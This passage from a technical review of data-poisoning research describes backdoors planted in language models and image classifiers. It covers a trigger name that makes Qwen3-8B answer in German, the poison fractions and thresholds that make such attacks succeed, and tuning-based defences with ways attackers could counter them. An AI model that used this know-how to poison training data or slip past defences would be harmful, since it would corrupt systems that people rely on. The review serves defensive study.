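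Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link from the regression to real language models is a hypothesis. They argue that a limited training time acts like the clipping level, because gradient descent learns slowest in the directions where the loss is flattest. Poison has the most leverage in those directions, so its influence grows with training. On this account, stopping early limits the damage but also leaves part of the clean task unlearned.

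### When clean data strengthen the poison

The pretraining results suggest that extra clean data do little to weaken a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which extra clean data were necessary for learning the backdoor. They call the effect homeopathic learning, after the homeopathic claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these examples with LoRA, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. Next, they added 100,000 similar lists, generated without the German instruction and for other users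 or no named user. With this larger dataset, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the difference, since the 5,000 examples still had no effect after as many training steps as the full mixture received. Even 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the size of the training set fixed at 30,000, the success rate rose from zero to 59% at φ = 30%, then fell back to zero at φ = 100%. A second set of runs peaked at φ = 35% with a lower success rate, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. But a curve that falls again at high φ is very different from the S shape in the earlier sections, and a defender who tests suspicious data on its own could badly underestimate its effect.

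The effect also appears without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then called 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, but without them the network also called 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s a 7. It had learned to call these digits 7 whether or not they had the patch, and the clean images taught it to do so only when the patch was present.

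The clean data must resemble the poisoned data. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. The number of poisoned examples must also reach a minimum. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while the model answered in German 18% of the time at the end of training with 500 and 70% with 1,500. That minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, and the model started to learn the behavior when a batch contained roughly one poisoned example on average.

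The same threshold cannot apply to the attack of Souly and colleagues. For their largest model, a batch would have needed about a billion tokens to contain one poisoned document on average, far more than any practical batch. A batch of clean examples may drown out the very faint trace of German in a list of numbers, but not random tokens after a trigger, which are a strong signal.

Clarke and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA correction, which limits how complex it can be, in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Backdoor success was between 83% and 94% at every rank from 1 to 64, so limiting the rank gave no protection. The optimizer mattered far more, and the model never learned the German backdoor when plain gradient descent replaced AdamW. The number-list runs that peaked at 59% used a small amount of adapter dropout, while the second set, which had a lower peak, used none. The two sets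 also used different training data, but they give no sign that dropout protected against the backdoor.

### What the ridge account implies for weight decay

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression that has only two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). On a poisoned example, let x be the part of the model's response that comes from the task and y the part that comes from the trigger. The poisoned examples ask for a total response of θ. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so they push x towards zero. If r measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, the model minimizes

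$$n_p(\theta-x-y)^2+r\,n_c\,x^2+a\,x^2+b\,y^2$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The last two terms are the penalty. If the task feature has strength s_task and the trigger feature has strength s_trig, then a = λ/s_task² and b = λ/s_trig². A name is a small part of a long prompt, so s_trig is much smaller than s_task, and b is much larger than a. Producing the trait through the trigger therefore costs far more than producing it through the task.

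At the minimum, the remaining error pushes equally on both parts, so n_p(θ − x − y) equals both (a + r n_c)x and by. Solving for y gives the share of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger:

$$L=\frac{y}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{b}{n_p}+\dfrac{b}{a+r\,n_c}}$$

Without clean data, the last term is b/a, which is large, so the model links the trait almost entirely to the task. The trait therefore never appears on ordinary questions, which don't contain the task. Clean data penalize this link, so the model links the trait to the trigger instead.

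Clarke and colleagues note that this penalty is equivalent to weight decay, but they don't work out what happens when it changes. Since a and b are both proportional to λ, the formula gives a direct answer. The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and b = 1,500, as the baseline, with clean examples that match the poison perfectly (r = 1):

| Penalty relative to baseline | L, 5,000 poisoned examples alone | L, with 100,000 clean examples added | Poisoned examples needed for L = 50%, with 100,000 clean |
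|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 97% | 150 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 76% | 1,520 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 61% | 3,090 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 24% | 17,600 |

L is a share of the trait, not an attack success rate, but a higher L should mean a more successful attack. Without clean data, the penalty has almost no effect, because b/a does not contain λ. With plenty of clean data, the last term in the formula nearly vanishes, so L is close to n_p/(n_p + b). The number of poisoned examples needed is then proportional to λ, as for the single-pixel trigger in a linear classifier. The penalty lowers L at every poison fraction but does not change the most effective fraction, which is √r/(1 + √r) when a is small.

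One reason not to take the formula's numbers literally is that it predicts a peak near 50% for clean examples that closely match the poison, whereas the experiments gave 30% to 35%. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean ones, or why the optimizer and batch size mattered.

Clarke and colleagues haven't tested the proportionality to λ either. They trained nearly all their language models without weight decay. The one configuration that used it, at 0.01, was for a separate experiment on risky financial advice. That configuration also had a lower learning rate and a different adapter, so it can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

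The ridge formula fits runs without weight decay, so something else must have kept the model close to its starting point. This was probably the limited number of steps, since early stopping acts much like a penalty. If so, adding weight decay would make little difference until its effect exceeded that of early stopping. Under LoRA, weight decay would at least pull the model back towards its original weights, as the formula assumes. In pretraining, there is no earlier model to return to, and weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero.

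## Can a defender choose training settings that raise the poison budget?

Before a final training run, engineers usually do a hyperparameter search, in which they try many combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. The same search could look for settings that make a backdoor harder to plant, but it would need a different measure, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary held-out data.

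### Tuning the penalty on trusted data

Some attackers only want to make a classifier less accurate. The damage shows on ordinary data, so the owner can respond to it. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) studied attacks of this kind, not backdoors. They objected to analyses that choose the regularization strength λ once and keep it regardless of the amount of poison. Xiao and colleagues (2015) had kept λ fixed in this way and found linear classifiers very vulnerable under every penalty they tried. An owner with a few trusted examples could instead choose λ again after the data was poisoned.

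They write the contest between attacker and defender as one problem inside another, which mathematicians call bilevel optimization:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{P}\;L(V,\theta^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_\theta\;L(D\cup P,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training on the clean examples D and the poisoned examples P. In the outer problem, the attacker changes P to raise the loss on V, a small set of trusted examples, and the defender changes λ to lower it. (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the penalty weight as e^λ, so their λ is the logarithm of the one here.) The attacker knows everything, including V. This is unrealistic but gives a worst case.

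Nobody can solve this problem exactly at a useful size. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore trained a model for 140 to 800 steps and worked backwards through those steps to find how a small change in each poisoned pixel, or in λ, would affect the loss on V. They moved the pixels to raise the loss and λ to lower it, and repeated the cycle 120 to 180 times. This finds a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest one.

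The experiments used three pairs of classes: 0 against 8 from MNIST, trousers against pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and airplanes against frogs from CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training images and 500 trusted ones (1,000 for CIFAR-10). Poisoned images replaced up to 1,750 of the training images (φ = 35%). The models were logistic regression and small networks with two hidden layers, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

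Their plots show test error rising steeply with φ when there was no penalty or when λ was set by cross-validation on clean data. A very large fixed λ kept the rise moderate but made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. The classifier with retuned λ matched the unpenalized one on clean data and came close to the heavily penalized one under strong attack. The retuned λ increased with φ and then levelled off. Retuning helped the networks more than logistic regression, which they attribute to the networks' extra capacity that an attacker can exploit.

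The penalties were strong by the standards of deep learning. For logistic regression, the fixed λ was 1,000 on the first two datasets and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Training at the stated learning rates would diverge if those values applied to an averaged loss, so they probably correspond to about 0.2 and 2 for an averaged loss. Typical weight decay for an image classifier is hundreds of times smaller.

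For backdoors too, a test at one λ understates what a defender who can change λ might achieve. But the same way of choosing λ does not work here, because it relies on the trusted examples revealing the damage. In the linear example with m = 2 and a trigger of strength 6, an attacker with φ = 2.2% flips half of the triggered inputs when there is no penalty, yet clean accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 97.1%. With 500 trusted images, the sampling error of an accuracy estimate is about 0.7 points, so the owner would see almost no reason to raise λ.

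Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, advise organizations that train on untrusted data to readjust their settings regularly. That would help against a backdoor only if the validation data contained triggered inputs.

### A test backdoor as a probe

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes how a model owner can get triggered inputs by planting a backdoor. The owner adds an artificial trigger to a few training examples, trains a model, and measures how often the trigger works on validation data. The owner then does the real training run with settings that keep this success rate low while preserving clean accuracy. The method changes the data and the settings but not the training code, so it also suits companies that train through an outside service.

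The probe is deliberately easy to learn. It covers 5% of the input with random values and always has the same target label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the trigger replaces about 154 of them, or roughly five rows in one colour channel. For text, the trigger is a token that never appears in ordinary sentences, repeated many times in a row. Before using a pattern, the owner checks that a model trained without the probe does not already respond to it.

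The quantity to raise is a threshold on the poison-fraction curve that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the resistance point. They define it as the φ at which the curve stops accelerating and begins to flatten. In practice they use the φ at which attack success is halfway between its lowest and highest values, so it is roughly the poison budget for 50% success. (Their printed formula takes half the difference between those two values, which gives the midpoint only if a clean model never outputs the target label. In a two-class task, a clean model may do so half the time.)

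Such a large trigger is meant to give a lower bound on the poison needed, since a real attacker who wants a small, faint or complicated trigger should need more than the probe does. An even larger patch would need less, but the argument is that such a backdoor would be pointless, because specially designed patches that cover 2% to 10% of an image can already fool an unpoisoned model.

They first run an ordinary search for accuracy, which trained 99 models in the experiments. They then train 27 models with the probe planted at values of φ from 0.001% to 1% to find the threshold. Next, they fix φ at twice that threshold and train 360 models with different settings. A much higher φ would force the search to sacrifice too much accuracy, and a lower one would make the search trivial because no model would learn the probe. Finally, they measure the threshold again with the chosen settings.

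For search software that accepts only one objective, they combine the two goals into a single score:

$$\omega\cdot(\text{clean accuracy})-(1-\omega)\cdot(\text{probe success}),\qquad \omega=\frac{\Delta_{\text{probe}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{probe}}}$$

Here Δ_clean is the clean accuracy the owner would give up to reduce the probe's success by Δ_probe. An owner willing to give up 3 points of clean accuracy to reduce the probe's success from 100% to zero sets ω to 100/103, or about 0.97.

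The whole procedure takes about 500 training runs. At 8 to 10 minutes each on CIFAR-10, that is 65 to 85 hours on one graphics card. On ImageNet a run took 170 minutes, so 500 full runs would take about two months, although unpromising runs were stopped early. A developer of a large language model couldn't repeat pretraining hundreds of times and would have to tune a much smaller model and hope that the settings carried over.

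### What the search gained

The probe's threshold rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 on the five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The image models were ResNet-18 networks, and the text model was BERT. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of poisoned examples:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Threshold, before → after | Factor | Poisoned examples, before → after |
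|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4 | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (is the person smiling?) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9 | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3 | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5 | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9 | 10 → 39 |

(The running text gives 0.27% as the first Fashion-MNIST threshold, but two tables in the paper have 0.035%.)

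The factor for CIFAR-10 is imprecise because it starts from only three images. If the true starting point were two or four, the factor would be 8 or 4. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks, since the error rate on CIFAR-10 rises from 10.7% to 13.5%, which is about a quarter more mistakes. The networks trained for only 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, so their baseline accuracy was well below what ResNet-18 can reach. It is unclear whether a fully trained network would lose as much accuracy.

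Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then checked on CIFAR-10 whether the chosen settings also hindered other backdoors:

| Backdoor | Poisoned images needed, before → after | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3 → 16 | 5.3 |
| Correctly labelled images with an added pattern | 9 → 33 | 3.7 |
| One trigger with two target labels | 27 → 72 | 2.7 |
| Single pixel | 97 → 294 | 3.0 |
| Patch that moves and changes size | 128 → 388 | 3.0 |

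All four needed more poison than the probe, both before and after tuning, so the probe did give a lower bound on this dataset. It also overstated the gain from tuning, since the amount of poison each of the four needed rose by no more than a factor of 3.7.

Larger increases in the poison budget soon reduce clean accuracy too much. In a further series of experiments on CIFAR-10, settings that tripled the number of images the single-pixel attack needed lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Settings that raised the number about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, so the second tripling took about six times as much accuracy as the first. Raising the number nearly fiftyfold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, which left a classifier that was right less than half the time.

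### Which settings mattered

No single setting explained most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a standard statistical method, fANOVA, to estimate how much each setting contributed to the variation between models:

| Setting | Importance for clean accuracy | Importance for the probe's success |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Label noise | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Batch size | 0.03 | 0.05 |
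| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Optimizer | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Label noise deliberately gives some training examples wrong labels. The clipping here shortens the gradient of a whole batch, which takes much less computation than DP-SGD's per-example clipping.

If these figures are shares of the total variation, as is usual for this method, the nine settings individually account for only 37% of the variation in the probe's success. Combinations of settings would account for the rest, so an engineer could not get the same benefit by changing one setting. The choice of optimizer had the largest effect on clean accuracy but not on resistance, which explains how the search could find settings that reduced accuracy only slightly.

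Weight decay came joint last. Lachnit and Karame also found that, during a federated attack, it had the smallest effect of the settings they tested. But the search covered values only from 0.0000001 to 0.001, and the probe is the kind of trigger that weight decay hinders least. In a linear classifier on raw pixels, with a trigger in an area that is dark in every clean image and the φ of 0.012% that the CIFAR-10 search used, a penalty of 0.001 would leave about 86% of the response to a patch of 154 random values but only about 11% of the response to a single bright pixel. Deep networks with normalization don't follow this arithmetic closely, but a search guided by a large probe could undervalue weight decay as a defence against small triggers.

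That search did not include dropout, which appeared only in a small experiment on Fashion-MNIST where the search could also change the network's design, including its activation function and layer shapes. The threshold rose from about 17 poisoned images to 115, a factor of 6.9, while clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Both results are better than those of the ordinary search on the same dataset, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropout.

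The average accuracy in these tables also hides lower accuracy on rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, the resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. Zhu and colleagues saw the same effect on rare news articles when they narrowed the bottleneck of a language model.

### How an attacker can respond

The attacker's simplest response is to add more poison, which the resistant settings do not prevent. Enlarging the trigger may be more effective. On the tuned CIFAR-10 network, the single-pixel attack needed 294 poisoned images and the probe needed 16. An attacker who can switch from the single pixel to the probe therefore cuts the poison budget by a factor of 18, while tuning had raised it by a factor of three.

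Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov would reply that an attacker who can use such a large trigger doesn't need a backdoor. This is convincing when the attacker can examine the model and design a patch for it, but less so when the attacker can only contribute data. Some patches work on models their designer has never seen, but a poisoner can choose any pattern in advance and count on the model to learn it. Even so, tuning also raised the number of poisoned images needed for the large trigger, so the original three are no longer enough.

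Real attacks may also differ from the probe in ways other than size. The four other backdoors came from one dataset and one type of network, and all were image triggers that a network learns more easily as φ grows. The German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues worked best when diluted with plenty of clean data, and a search that assumes an S-shaped curve could miss this. Measuring Cinà and colleagues' backdoor learning slope would take less computation than hundreds of poisoned runs, but the slope is not a reliable guide for deep networks.

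The data used for tuning may already contain the attacker's poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rely on trusted examples for this reason, since ordinary cross-validation would put poison in every split. The probe is less sensitive to this problem because networks can learn several backdoors at once, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between the probe and an existing backdoor with a different trigger. If the two triggers match, a model trained without the probe will already respond to the probe's trigger, and the owner can generate another pattern. Poison in the validation data also favors settings that learn the attacker's backdoor, because the attacker's labels count as correct there. This raises their measured accuracy by at most φ, or 0.1 percentage points when φ is 0.1%.

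In federated learning, the server can't hide its settings from malicious clients, who may adjust their own in response. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a weaker attacker who controls only the data on some devices. On CIFAR-10 divided among 100 users, tuning the training settings raised the share of users the attacker had to control from 4% to 9% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

### When a factor of three to five matters

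A higher poison budget makes an attack harder even when it doesn't stop it. When the data come from many users, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect the cost of an attack to be roughly proportional to the amount of poison, because the attacker has to create accounts, get past moderators or take over devices. Suppose a company collects 50,000 images and accepts at most ten from each account. Tuning would raise the number of accounts needed for the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 from 10 to 30, which would make little difference to someone who can automate account creation. The attack with correctly labelled images would need four accounts instead of one, which could stop someone who has only one.

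Tuning helps the defender most when the attacker's number of poisoned images falls on the steep part of the success curve. If tuning tripled the number of images needed for each success rate in Granziol and Flynn's longer experiments, an attacker with fifteen images would drop from 51% success to 2%. The same shift has much less effect higher up the curve. On their curve for a learning rate of 0.01, an attacker with 500 images would drop only from about 90% to about 70%.

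A defender seldom knows how much poison an attacker can supply. Suppose it could be anything from one example to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Multiplying the poison budget by four then stops the attacker in about 15% of cases, because a factor of four covers about 0.6 of one tenfold range, and there are four such ranges. If a limit on contributions keeps every attacker below 100 examples, this doubles to 30%, provided the budget was no more than 25 examples before tuning. Tuning therefore helps more when the defender also limits how much any one source can contribute. It helps least where poison is easy to add, as in web text for pretraining, where an attacker may need only about 250 documents.

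Tuning could also be combined with a filter that removes suspicious examples. If the two defences were independent, a threefold gain from tuning and the roughly eightfold gain from Li, Chen and colleagues' dropout-based detector would multiply to about 24-fold. They may not be independent, though. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite work by Koh and colleagues on attacks against a linear classifier, in which a stronger regularization penalty sometimes made outlier detectors less effective. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave combining regularization with data filtering to future research.
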